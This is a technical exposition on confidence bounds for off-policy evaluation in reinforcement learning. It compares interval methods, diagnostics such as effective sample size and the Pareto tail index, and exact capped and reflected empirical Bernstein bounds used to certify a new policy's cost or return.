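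The experiments measured two-sided 95% coverage on four problems: a shop's inventory, a simulator of sepsis treatment, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, and a problem based on hospital records of patients who received potassium.

| Problem | Runs | DR-PPI coverage | CP-Gen coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 50 | 96% | 98% |
| Sepsis | 50 | 96% | 92% |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 96% | 92% |
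| Hospital records | 50 | 98% | 94% |

Mandyam and colleagues attribute the coverage figures below 95% to an approximation in CP-Gen, but 25 or 50 runs are too few to establish that true coverage is below 95%. The 92% in the sepsis problem means four misses in 50 runs, and an interval with exactly 95% coverage would miss at least four times in 24% of such experiments.

The DR-PPI results are more informative when pooled, with the intervals missing in six of 175 runs, or 3.4%. If the real error rate had averaged 8.8%, the rate that Karampatziakis and colleagues found for the normal interval, six or fewer misses would have occurred less than 1% of the time. A normal approximation can therefore reach its nominal two-sided coverage on this kind of data, at least in these problems.

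Two features of the method help explain this. Mandyam and colleagues cap the largest weights where necessary, at a limit that grows as √n. For a log of 60 episodes, a limit of exactly √n would be 7.7, which is low enough to remove most of the skewness that causes undercoverage. They do not include the resulting bias in their theory. The intervals are also wide. In one sepsis data set, the DR-PPI interval ran from −1.45 to −0.26, while the true value was −0.56.

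The hospital figure needs extra caution because nobody has run the new policy there. Mandyam and colleagues split the patients into lower-dose and higher-dose groups, inferred a policy from each, and used the average outcome of the higher-dose group as the true value. Patients who received higher doses may have differed in other ways, so the study tested the interval against an approximation of the true value. Splitting patients by dose also leaves little overlap between the two policies.

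Mandyam and colleagues checked ordinary importance-sampling intervals on only one data set per problem. The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true value in all four problems, but an interval with a real error rate of 20% would do so 41% of the time. They recommend using whichever of the bootstrap and DR-PPI intervals is narrower. This is risky for a safety test because, even if each interval misses the true value only 5% of the time, choosing one after seeing the data can produce an error rate of up to 10%. The importance-sampling interval also tends to be narrow when the log lacks the large weights, so the rule favours this interval when it is least reliable.

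A single data set can expose a very large error. Importance sampling on the real and synthetic episodes combined gave intervals that missed the true value in all four problems. For sepsis, the normal interval ran from −0.002 to 0.006, more than half a unit above the true value. The extra episodes narrowed the interval but did not correct the model's bias.

They also measured what happens when the tester has the wrong probabilities for the old policy. In the inventory problem, the old policy chose among 11 order sizes with equal probability. The researchers raised the recorded probabilities of five order sizes by a fixed amount and lowered those of five others by the same amount.

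| Error in each probability | DR-PPI coverage | CP-Gen coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 98% |
| 0.005 | 94% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 82% | 84% |
| 0.03 | 72% | 80% |

With 50 runs per figure, only the larger drops are clear. Small errors in the recorded probabilities multiply over the 20 steps of an episode, so a probability that is 0.01 too low at every step makes the importance weight about ten times too large. The earlier experiments on multi-step problems used the old policy's exact probabilities, so they provide little evidence about logs where those probabilities have to be estimated.

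### Why the results differ

Thomas and Hanna and colleagues found error rates near 5% for lower bounds on return, while Karampatziakis and colleagues found 8.8% for two-sided intervals. The direction of the bound may explain most of this difference. In the earlier expansion, the errors of order 1/√n cancel in a two-sided interval. For a 95% interval, the next term adds about 0.23γ²/n to the total error rate when a few large weights dominate the data. An excess of 3.8 percentage points over the nominal 5% corresponds to γ/√n = 0.41.

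With that amount of skewness, the upper end would be wrong in about 7.8% of logs and the lower end in about 1.0%, compared with a nominal 2.5% each. A researcher who counted only lower bounds would therefore call the method cautious, even though its upper bounds would fail about three times as often as they should. The 40 data sets must have differed in skewness, so these figures illustrate the effect and do not estimate the actual split. None of the experiments in this section reports the error rate of an upper bound separately, although a cost test depends on that rate.

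Coverage also depends on the choice of estimate. Thomas's self-normalised bounds failed much more often when the new policy was worse than the old one, a case that Hanna and colleagues barely tested. Spear and colleagues also found poor coverage for bootstrap intervals around self-normalised estimates. DR-PPI had better two-sided coverage, using limited weights and a correction from real data.

Sample size explains little about coverage unless it is compared with the overlap between the policies. In the example of harmful actions, the t upper bound fails 36.6% of the time with a log of 100 episodes, even though n/w_max = 10. The harmful action has a weight of 10 but appears in only 1% of logged episodes, so the log contains one harmful action on average. A log of 10,000 episodes would contain about 100, and the t bound would fail at close to its nominal rate. But if the harmful action were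 a hundred times rarer under both policies, with its weight still 10, a log of 10,000 episodes would again contain one on average, and the upper bound would again fail in more than a third of logs.

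## Warning signs in a single data set

A tester with one log cannot observe a bound's error rate, but can check whether the log looks too small for its importance weights. A bad result on any of the checks below is usually good reason to distrust a t or bootstrap bound. A good result is weaker evidence that the bound is reliable, because most of the checks use only the weights that happened to be logged.

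### The average weight

The weights have an expected value of 1, so their average, w̄ = Σw_i / n, should be close to 1. An average well below 1 suggests that the log lacks episodes with large weights. The shortfall, 1 − w̄, is then roughly the probability that the new policy would produce one of the missing episodes.

In the first 20-step example, the new policy chooses action A with probability 0.9. About 82% of logs of 10,000 episodes contain no episode with 19 or 20 A's, although 39% of episodes under the new policy would have that many. The average weight in those logs is typically about 0.6, and a single episode with 19 A's would raise it to about 2.

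Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, compared n with e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log w over episodes produced by the new policy. They proved that if the log weights are concentrated around D, the average weight probably falls well short of 1 when n is far below e^D, and the estimate is probably accurate when n is far above it. In the 20-step example e^D is about 1,600, but the log weights are so spread out that "far" means a factor of 20 or more. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, calculated that a 95% guarantee from their theorem would require 6.55 × 10¹² times e^D samples. The theorem is no use for choosing a sample size, but it does justify taking a low average weight seriously.

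Recording the wrong probabilities for the old policy also shifts the average weight. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, but the tester recorded the probabilities as 0.4 and 0.6, and the new policy uses 0.9 and 0.1. The average weight is then about 1.21 for one step and 44 for 20 steps, and a larger log does not correct the error.

The tester can also compute U for the weights themselves, as if every episode had a cost of 1. The true mean weight is 1, so a U below 1 means that the method has failed on this log. A U above 1 gives little information about the cost bound. If the missing episodes make up 1% of the new policy's behaviour, the average weight falls by only about 0.01, which ordinary variation can easily hide, yet those episodes may contain all of the harm.

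### The share of the largest weights

The largest weight's share of the total weight is Q = max w_i / Σw_i. The same ratio for weighted returns or costs, max X_i / ΣX_i, is the share of the estimate that comes from a single episode. In the earlier log of 20 episodes, this share was 62%.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest requiring the expected value of Q to be below a limit such as 0.01. The expected value is an average over many simulated logs, so the Q from one log is only a noisy estimate of it. A log of 100 episodes or fewer cannot meet the 0.01 limit, because Q is at least 1/n for a log of n episodes.

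They also give an example in which the check fails. In policy terms, the old policy chooses evenly among N actions, while the new policy takes one particular action slightly more than half the time and spreads the rest evenly. Every other action has a weight of exactly ½. With a million actions and 10,000 episodes, 99% of logs don't include the special action. In those logs Q is 0.0001, which looks excellent, although they contain no information about the action the new policy takes about half the time. The average weight of ½ would reveal the problem.

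In *importance sampling with infinite variance*, a blog post about their work, Xi'an shows a simulated run in which Q looks fine just before an enormous weight is drawn. Effective sample size can also look fine just before such a draw.

### Effective sample size

The usual formula is

ESS = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i².

The effective sample size equals n when the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. Testers commonly read it as the number of episodes from the new policy that would give an equally precise estimate.

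Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced how the formula arises. It begins as n times the variance of an average of direct samples, divided by the variance of the self-normalised estimate. Several approximations reduce this to n/(1 + Var(w)), and replacing Var(w) with its value in the logged data gives the formula above. Those steps discard the self-normalised estimate's bias and everything about the outcome. The formula also cannot fall below 1, even when the weights have infinite variance and n/(1 + Var(w)) is therefore 0.

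Effective sample size (ESS) does not depend on the outcome, which matters most in a test for rare harm. Elvira and colleagues consider the case where the target and proposal distributions are identical, so every weight is 1 and ESS equals n. As the event becomes rarer, the relative error of its estimated probability grows without limit, but ESS stays the same.

A low ESS is a more useful warning, though it can also mislead. Owen estimated the chance that a software project would take more than 70 days. His first attempt had an ESS of 4.9 from 10,000 simulated projects, and one project carried 43% of the weight. A better attempt had an ESS of about 7,470 from 200,000 projects, which is under 4%, but its variance was about 1,200 times smaller than that of unweighted simulation. The large weights fell on projects that finished early and contributed nothing to the estimate.

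Elvira and colleagues suggest replacing w_i in the formula with w_i times the absolute value of the outcome. If harm is recorded as yes or no and the harmful episodes all have equal weights, the result is the number of harmful episodes in the log, which is often the number a tester most needs.

ESS may still help to compare evaluations. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark study of rules for allocating a limited number of treatments, presents ESS as a validated way to rank evaluations by risk in advance. This is a more modest use of ESS than certifying that a single log is adequate.

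### The Pareto tail index

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, estimate how heavy the upper tail of the weights is:

1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n, rounded down.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high cutoff, to these weights, using the next largest weight as the cutoff.
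3. Report its estimated shape parameter, k̂.

If the tail index k is positive, only moments of order below 1/k exist, so the variance is finite if k is below 1/2 and the skewness if k is below 1/3. Vehtari and colleagues advise a warning when the estimate k̂ exceeds the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(n). That limit is 0.5 for 100 episodes, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for about 2,000 or more. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the same rule.

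The rule is too lenient for the tests discussed here because it applies to an estimate that replaces the largest weights with smoothed values. For two normal policies with the same mean, k is 1 − σ_b²/σ_e². If the new policy has three times the old one's variance, k is 0.67, so a log of several thousand episodes could pass even though the weights have infinite variance and the bootstrap fails. For unmodified weights, an earlier version of the paper, by Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), reported that plain importance sampling was very stable when k̂ was below 1/3, with errors increasing significantly as k approached 1/2. A limit of 1/3 is more sensible for a t or bootstrap bound.

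k̂ can detect trouble even when the weights are bounded, if the bound is far above any weight likely to be sampled. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a Student's t distribution to estimate a normal one, in up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights always had finite variance, but their upper limit reached about 2 × 10⁷⁷. By 128 dimensions, k̂ gave a clear warning and only a few samples had any practical weight, as also happens with long episodes.

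The tester should also compute k̂ for the weighted costs, since their tail can differ from that of the weights. But k̂ describes only the tail observed in the log. Vehtari and colleagues accept that an "artificial example" could have a thin observed tail and a thick true one, and cite the example with weights of ½. They never saw this in their own work except with very small samples. But it is a realistic possibility in safety tests with a few discrete actions, one of them rare and harmful.

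### Log size and the largest possible weight

The ratio n/w_max uses the largest weight that the two policies allow, whether or not the log contains it. It equals the average number of logged episodes kept by rejection sampling, which Whiteley describes in *Monte Carlo Methods*. This method keeps each episode with probability w/w_max, so the kept episodes are distributed exactly as if the new policy had produced them.

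In the 100-episode example of harmful actions, w_max is 10, so the log can provide about ten actual trials of the new policy. Certifying a 5% limit on harm with 95% confidence would take at least 59 trials, even if none of them were harmful.

A bound may hold even when the ratio is low, because the largest weight may belong to an episode that neither policy is likely to produce. It may also fail when the ratio is high if harm is rare under both policies.

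### When the harmful action is missing

Checks on logged weights can be badly misleading, as the 100-episode example shows. The table compares logs with zero, one and two harmful episodes when the true expected cost is 0.10.

| Check | No harmful episodes | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.909 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Largest weight's share | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Effective sample size | 100 | 55 | 42 |
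| t upper bound on cost | 0 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The log without harm has the highest possible ESS and the lowest possible Q, yet it is the only one of the three whose bound is wrong. Its 20 largest weights are identical, so there is no tail from which to estimate k̂. The average weight is only 9% below 1, which a tester might well accept. But because all the weights are equal, U for the weights is also 0.909, which is below 1, so larger weights must exist outside the log.

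Comparing the two policies gives a much clearer warning, even if the harmful action never appears in the data. For each logged situation, the tester can list every available action with its probability under both policies. In this example, the new policy takes the harmful action 10% of the time, and the old policy was expected to take it once in 100 episodes.

Kuzborskij and colleagues use the same information to compute their bound for one-step problems. They keep the logged situations, repeatedly draw new actions from the old policy, and recompute the weights, all without needing the rewards. A tester can do the same for any check on the weights. In the example, ESS is 100 in 37% of redrawn logs, 55 in another 37%, and lower in the rest, so an observed value of 100 reflects an action missing from the log. Q is at its minimum in the original log, but its expected value is 0.064, more than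 six times the suggested limit of 0.01.

Even a check based on both policies can fail if it ignores the outcome. In this example e^D is only about 1.2, because the policies mostly agree. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate result for estimating the probability of a rare event to within a small relative error. It uses only the episodes in which the event occurs, and here it gives a scale of 100 episodes. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026), which builds on this result, notes that the full theorem is more precise than the threshold alone, because the error also depends on the spread of the log weights.

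In longer episodes, a different action may lead to situations that are not in the log. The tester can still compare the policies in each logged situation, but redrawing whole episodes requires a simulator.

### Small variances and narrow intervals

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that checking whether the estimated variance of X̄, s²/n, is small cannot work as a general test of convergence, though many people use it as one. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The sample size needed for convergence can be arbitrarily large, so the test must sometimes pass far too early. The result's value is conceptual, because the sample sizes in the proof are impractically large (about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1).

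Their example shows the problem at ordinary sample sizes. Its weights are those of a 100-step episode in which the old policy chooses an action with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.7. They estimated the mean weight, which is 1, from samples of up to a million. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, falsely suggesting that the estimate had converged, whereas the expected value of Q correctly showed that small samples were inadequate. An accurate estimate requires a small variance, but the measured variance will also be small if the log lacks the large weights.

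Dutta, Liu and Tang (2026), in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that ESS is not a general measure of uncertainty either. Estimates with the same weights, and therefore the same ESS, can have different variances depending on how much the rewards vary. ESS is also of little use for judging methods that predict a policy's value with a fitted model, because their errors do not come from the weights in the same way. They recommend reporting the width of the confidence interval and using simulations to check its coverage.

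Judging intervals by their width without checking their coverage would make a safety test worse. In the earlier example with returns of 0.1 and 0.52, a log without the rare action gives a self-normalised interval of zero width above the old policy's value. Steier's rule would then approve the new policy, although the new policy is worse. Spear and colleagues found that the coverage of their kernel estimate deteriorated faster than its accuracy because the intervals were centred in the wrong place.

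### Simulating coverage for one's own problem

The procedure for measuring error rates also works for a single planned test, provided the simulation copies that test as closely as possible, with the same policies, number of test episodes, estimate, bound and δ. The simulator needs an outcome for every action that either policy can take, but the situations can come from the training episodes. For each simulated log, the tester records errors in L and U separately, whether the policy passes, and how wide the interval is. The tester should run the simulation before looking at the test episodes, so that the test result cannot influence which bound to report.

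*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for 300 repetitions, so several thousand would be better for a test with δ = 0.05. Each repetition takes little compute when it needs only a reweighted average. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists coverage and average width side by side, so readers can easily see when a method achieves coverage only because its intervals are very wide.

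The tester should try several log sizes near the real one, because one extra episode can change the error rate sharply when outcomes are yes or no. Setting the new policy's true cost just above the permitted limit also helps, because every approval in that simulation is then a false one.

The outcomes built into the simulator can determine the measured coverage. A simulator fitted to a 100-episode log without harm gives every action a cost of 0. The true value in the simulation is then 0, the upper bound is always 0, and the measured coverage is 100%. If the tester instead assigns any positive cost to the unseen action, the same simulation gives an error rate of 36.6%. Resampling the logged episodes to create new logs has the same flaw. Actions with little or no data therefore need a range of assumed costs, including the worst plausible one.

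A simulator can also understate variation by returning average costs. If each episode has a 1% chance of a cost of 1, 36.6% of 100-episode logs contain no cost, even when the two policies are identical. A simulator that returns the average cost of 0.01 every time would never produce such a log.

The simulation can miss other errors if it makes the same assumptions as the real test. If the tester only has estimates of the old policy's probabilities, the simulation should generate actions from one set of probabilities and compute weights from a slightly different set. If the same customers appear in many episodes, it should generate several related episodes per customer. A bound that fails in even one plausible version of the simulation is not safe to use on the real log. A bound that passes in every version may still fail on the real log because of a problem that none of them simulates.

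## Clipping and the empirical Bernstein bound

An exact bound relies on a proof instead of a simulation, but the proof needs assumptions about the data. A lower bound on return needs weaker assumptions than an upper bound on cost.

### What an exact bound has to assume

Suppose every weighted cost in a log of 100 episodes is 0. The new policy may be harmless, or one episode in 10,000 may have a weighted cost of 5,000, which would make the mean 0.5. In the second case, 99% of logs of this size would contain no such episode, so a method that uses only the 100 values cannot distinguish the two cases.

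Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no formula can solve this problem. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, gives the version that matters for weighted costs. Without some further restriction, nobody can construct a useful upper confidence bound for the mean of a nonnegative variable from a finite sample.

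Suppose a method's U is valid for all nonnegative distributions. Take any such distribution and change it so that, with a tiny probability ε, it produces a huge value M. The new mean is at least εM, so U must be at least εM in at least 1 − δ of logs. But with probability at least 1 − nε, a log of n episodes contains no M and looks exactly like a log from the original distribution. So U must also be at least εM in at least 1 − δ − nε of the original logs. However small ε is, we can choose M to make εM as large as we like, so U must be infinite in at least 1 − δ of the original logs. Student's t and the bootstrap always give a finite U, so neither can be exact.

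This argument does not apply to a lower bound, because an unseen large value can only raise the mean. A bound L that was already below the mean stays below it when such a value is included.

To get an upper bound as well, one usually assumes a known range, as Romano and Wolf (2000) do by restricting the data to values between 0 and 1. Weighted costs lie between 0 and b, where b is the largest weight that the two policies allow. Importance weights also have a mean of 1, and a later part of this section uses this restriction to avoid needing b.

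### Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound

Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest exact bound for values between 0 and b:

L = X̄ − b·√[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

U = X̄ + b·√[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

It uses nothing from the log except the average, so the margin is the same whether the values vary a lot or hardly at all. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that also uses the sample standard deviation s:

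L = X̄ − s·√[2 ln(2/δ) / n] − 7b·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

U = X̄ + s·√[2 ln(2/δ) / n] + 7b·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The last term, the range term, mostly compensates for not knowing the true standard deviation σ. If σ were known, Bennett's inequality would give a margin of σ·√[2 ln(1/δ)/n] + b·ln(1/δ)/(3n). Maurer and Pontil prove that σ exceeds s by more than b·√[2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)] with probability at most δ. They allow each of these two bounds a failure probability of δ/2 and substitute the bound on σ into Bennett's inequality. The allowance for σ then adds about 2b·ln(2/δ)/n to the margin, and Bennett's range term adds b·ln(2/δ)/(3n), so the coefficients sum to 7/3.

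This allowance is what Student's t lacks. In the 100-episode example of harmful actions, where the largest weight is 10, a log without harm has s = 0 and a t upper bound of 0. The empirical Bernstein bound allows σ to be as high as 2.7 in that log. (It is really 0.995.)

The resulting bound is valid but not very useful. With no harm logged and δ = 0.05, U equals the range term, which is 0.87. Hoeffding's U is 1.22, which is above the maximum possible cost of 1.

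Hoeffding's margin is proportional to b/√n, while the empirical Bernstein margin depends on b only through a range term proportional to b/n. With 100 times as many episodes, Hoeffding's margin shrinks by a factor of 10 and the range term by a factor of 100. In this example, reducing the typical margin to 0.05 takes about 59,900 episodes with Hoeffding's inequality and about 5,900 with the empirical Bernstein bound.

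When episodes are long, dividing by n does not make the range term small enough to be useful. In the first 20-step example, where the new policy picks action A with probability 0.9, the largest weight is about 127,000. With 10,000 episodes, the range term is 110, while the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1.

### Clipping the largest weights

The largest possible weight dominates these bounds even if no logged episode has a weight near it. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) removed this dependence by clipping, which sets every weight at or above a chosen limit R to zero. If costs or returns lie between 0 and 1, the clipped values lie between 0 and R, so R replaces b in the range term.

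They developed the method for placing advertisements on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Over five weeks they logged 22 million result pages while randomly varying the scores that an advertisement needed for a prominent position. From this log they estimated the effects of other score requirements. They also tested requirements about 18% lower on separate traffic, and the results closely matched the estimates. This was an easy case because the importance weights for an 18% shift have a variance of only about 0.55, compared with nearly 20,000 in the 20-step example.

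Bottou and colleagues set R to the fifth largest weight in the log, which gave "very consistent results in practice". They admit in a footnote that this is a slight abuse, because the theory requires choosing R before seeing the data. Thomas therefore classes their bound as approximate. The proof assumes a constant range and independent episodes. Under the fifth-largest rule, the range changes from log to log, and whether an episode keeps its weight depends on the weights of the others.

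This rule probably reduces coverage only slightly, because it does not choose R to raise the bound. Coverage would fall much more if a tester tried twenty limits on the same log and reported the highest L, for the same reason that it falls when a tester tries twenty policies and keeps whichever passes.

The rule can also discard the whole log when weights take few values. In the 100-episode example, if the log has fewer than five harmful episodes, the fifth largest weight is 0.909. Every weight is then at or above the limit, so the rule discards them all.

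### The capped lower bound

Thomas and colleagues arrived at a similar idea independently. They cap large values instead of dropping them, and they choose the limit in a way that keeps the bound exact. Thomas later named the result the collapsed upper tail inequality, or CUT. For a limit c it works as follows:

1. Replace each weighted return X_i with Y_i = min(X_i, c). This can only lower the mean, so E[Y] ≤ E[X].
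2. Divide by c, so that the values lie between 0 and 1.
3. Apply the empirical Bernstein bound to get a lower bound on the mean of Y_i/c.
4. Multiply by c. The result is a lower bound on E[Y], and therefore on E[X]:

L = Ȳ − s_Y·√[2 ln(2/δ) / n] − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here Ȳ and s_Y are the average and standard deviation of the capped values. The largest possible weight b no longer appears, so the tester does not need to know it.

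Capping keeps more of the data than clipping because it counts a value above the limit c as c. The limit applies to the weighted return X rather than to the weight. For example, an episode with a weight of 50 and a return of 0.02 has X = 1, so a limit of 10 on X leaves it unchanged, while a limit of 10 on the weight would remove the episode or reduce its weight.

A small c keeps the range term small but removes much of the mean, and a large c does the opposite, as the table shows for the 20-step example. Every return in this example is 1, so the true value is 1. The bounds use the true mean and variance of the capped values instead of sample estimates.

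| Limit c | Mean after capping | L, 10,000 episodes | L, 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 19 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 175 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 1,574 | 0.64 | −1.3 | 0.56 |
| 14,165 | 0.89 | −13 | 0.59 |
| 127,482 (no cap) | 1 | −113 | −0.48 |

The best clipping limit grows with the size of the log, from around 20 for 10,000 episodes to around 14,000 for a million. Even with the best limit, the lower bound from 10,000 episodes is only a tenth of the policy's true expected return.

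To find a good c without invalidating the proof, Thomas and colleagues set aside one twentieth of the episodes. They use the average and variance of these episodes to predict what L would be on the rest for each possible c. They pick the c with the highest prediction, but never let c fall below 1, and then compute L on the remaining episodes. In his thesis, Thomas sets aside one fifth, reasoning that this gives up at most 20% of the data, and calls the choice of split ad hoc.

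If a policy search has already used a fifth of the log, setting aside more episodes to choose c leaves only 64% for the final bound. A tester could instead choose c on the search episodes. The proof would still hold because the bound doesn't use those episodes, but c might be poorly tuned because the search favours policies that do well on them. The tester could also fix ten values of c in advance, compute a bound for each on the full test set with δ/10, and take the highest. That raises the range term by 62% for a given c.

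The capped bound is much tighter than the uncapped bounds. Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 episodes of a simplified Mountain Car problem to compare four 95% lower bounds. The average weighted return was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703. Both figures imply a largest possible weighted return of about 1.5 billion, although the largest in the log was about 316. (The paper gives the maximum as roughly 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, which does not quite fit these results.) An older inequality by Anderson, which depends on the largest observed value rather than the largest possible one, gave 0.055. The capped bound, with a cap of around 100, gave 0.154.

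In his gridworld experiments, Thomas also compared capping with the fifth-largest clipping rule on the same importance weights. The capped bound was tighter every time, even though only the capped bound is exact. He attributes this mainly to the better choice of limit, and says that capping instead of clipping may also have helped.

When a log contains episodes from several old policies, each policy has its own largest weight. The empirical Bernstein bound must use the largest of these for every episode, whereas Hoeffding's inequality can use a separate range for each. Thomas gives an example with 100 values, one of which can reach 100 while the others cannot exceed 0.1. At δ = 0.05, the empirical Bernstein range term is 8.7 and Hoeffding's margin is 1.2. (The thesis gives 0.01 for Hoeffding, apparently because of an extra division by n.) The full version of the capped bound allows a different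 limit for each episode, so one policy's extreme weights do not determine the limit for the others.

### Why capping makes a cost look too small

The derivation depends on capping lowering the mean. This is a problem for an upper bound on cost, because an upper bound on the capped mean can fall below the true mean.

In the 100-episode example, suppose the tester caps weights at 2. A harmful episode then counts as 2 instead of 10, and the mean of the weighted costs drops from 0.1 to 0.02. Clipping at the same limit would drop it to 0. A valid upper bound on the capped mean may therefore not be an upper bound on the policy's true cost.

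The mistake can go unnoticed in a small log. With 100 episodes and no harm logged, the empirical Bernstein upper bound on the capped cost is 0.17, which is above 0.1 only because the range term is so large. More data tightens the bound around the capped cost, which is the wrong quantity, and the typical bound falls to 0.054 with 1,000 episodes and 0.027 with 10,000.

This mistake is easy to make because limiting the weights is a standard way to reduce variance, and many software tools do it before any bound is computed. A tester who receives weights that have already been capped should treat any upper bound on cost computed from them as invalid unless the calculation also accounts for the weight that capping removed.

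### Reflection

Thomas notes that a tester can get an upper bound from a lower bound by reversing the returns. For a cost C between 0 and 1, the tester treats 1 − C as the return, computes a lower bound L on the mean of w·(1 − C), and reports U = 1 − L. The new policy's expected value of 1 − C is one minus its expected cost, so U is a valid upper bound on the expected cost whenever L is a valid lower bound. Capping is safe here too, because lowering L raises U.

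If the tester weights the costs first and then subtracts them from their maximum of 10, nearly all the values in the example equal 10. A cap of 2 would reduce these to 2, and the resulting U could not be below 8. Thomas therefore recommends flipping the returns before weighting them.

In the 100-episode example, w·(1 − C) is 0.909 for an ordinary episode and 0 for a harmful one, despite the harmful episode's weight of 10. A natural limit is c = 0.909, which the tester can calculate from the two policies without looking at the log. Because larger values are clipped to c, the bound holds even if the rare action is sometimes harmless. When the log contains no harm, the average is 0.909, s is 0 and the range term is 0.079, so L is 0.830 and U is 0.17.

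| Upper bound on cost, no harm logged (true cost 0.1) | Weighted cost | Reflected |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0 | 0.091 |
| Hoeffding | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.87 | 0.17 |

The reflected empirical Bernstein bound never fails at this sample size, since logs with harmful episodes give an even higher U. It reaches a typical margin of 0.05 with about 230 episodes, compared with 5,900 before reflection.

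The reflected Student's t bound is still not exact, because it fails in every log that contains no harm. But it now misses by so little that using it changes which policies pass. If the permitted level of harm is 0.05, the ordinary t bound approves this policy in more than a third of logs, while the reflected bound never approves it.

The improvement comes from the weights. A little algebra shows that

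1 − average of w·(1 − C) = average of w·C + (1 − w̄),

where w̄ is the average weight. Reflection therefore takes the usual estimate of the cost and adds the shortfall of the average weight from 1. In a log without harm, w̄ is 0.909, and the missing 0.091 is close to the 10% of the new policy's behaviour that the log does not show. Reflection counts all of it as harm. The earlier warning sign, an average weight below 1, thus becomes part of the bound. It is also why an exact upper bound can do without a known largest weight here: the theorem about nonnegative variables does not apply to a method that also knows the mean of the weights.

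Bottou and colleagues had made the same correction in a different form. After clipping, they add back the largest possible outcome multiplied by one minus the average clipped weight. With a clipping limit of 2 in the example, the clipped cost has a mean of 0 and the clipped weights have a mean of 0.9, so the upper limit is 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. Capping gives 0.02 + 0.08, also 0.1. However, they bound the two averages separately, each with an error of up to δ, so the total error can reach 2δ. With a clipping limit just above 0.909 and a log without harm, their method gives 0.25, while reflection gives 0.17 with an error of at most δ.

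Keeping the parts separate helps the tester decide what data to collect. Bottou and colleagues point out that if the margin for sampling error is larger, the tester needs more data of the same kind. If the missing weight is larger, more such data will help little, and the old policy should explore more widely.

Reflection is also conservative when the old policy never takes some action. Missing actions lower the mean of the weighted returns, so they raise U when the return is 1 − C. In the earlier example of such an action, every weighted cost in the log is 0, but every weight is 0.8, so the reflected estimate of the cost is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is the true cost. The estimate would still be 0.2 if the missing action were harmless, because the log has no data on that action and reflection in effect assigns it the maximum cost of 1.

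The bound is still loose when episodes are long. If a policy in the 20-step example never causes cost, w·(1 − C) equals w, and the earlier table of lower bounds applies. With 10,000 episodes the best L is 0.10, so U is 0.90. With a million it is 0.41. The ordinary t bound would be 0 for this policy with any log, but it would also be 0 for a harmful policy if the log contained none of its harm.

### How much data an exact test needs

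The empirical Bernstein bound is exact but conservative, which explains the near-zero error rates in the gridworld experiments. Some of this conservatism is unrelated to large weights. Even if the average were normally distributed and the range term negligible, the margin at δ = 0.05 would be 2.72 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for a normal bound. The real error rate would be about 0.3%, and the bound would need 2.7 times as many episodes as the normal bound to reach the same margin.

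The gap is wider when there are few episodes and the weights are large. In the Mountain Car problem, 50 episodes could be enough for BCa. Thomas and colleagues report that the exact test could improve the policy with 900 episodes, and that cross-validation reduced this to 400.

Cross-validation leaves the bound unchanged and reduces the number by changing the candidate. It restricts the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and uses the training episodes to decide how far the mixture may move toward the new one. A candidate closer to the old policy has smaller weights. In the 20-step example, a mixture that moves a quarter of the way picks action A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. The largest weight falls from 127,000 to 38, and 10,000 episodes with a return of 1 typically give an uncapped L of 0.94. The tester can then prove some improvement, but gives up most of what was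 possible.

The digital marketing test needed far more data. Thomas and colleagues simulated customers who visit a website up to 20 times, with a new policy whose true expected number of clicks per customer was 0.086, compared with about 0.0765 for the old one. The capped bound needed 2 million episodes to certify any improvement at 95% confidence. Even then L was only 0.077, which certifies a gain of less than 1% when the true gain was 12%. With 5 million episodes, L reached 0.0803. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect 2 million episodes in a week or so, but a hospital would need decades.

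The capped bound works better with shorter episodes. In the ten-visit marketing problem from Thomas's thesis, 100,000 episodes gave a capped lower bound of 0.447% on the new policy's click rate, above the old policy's 0.432%.

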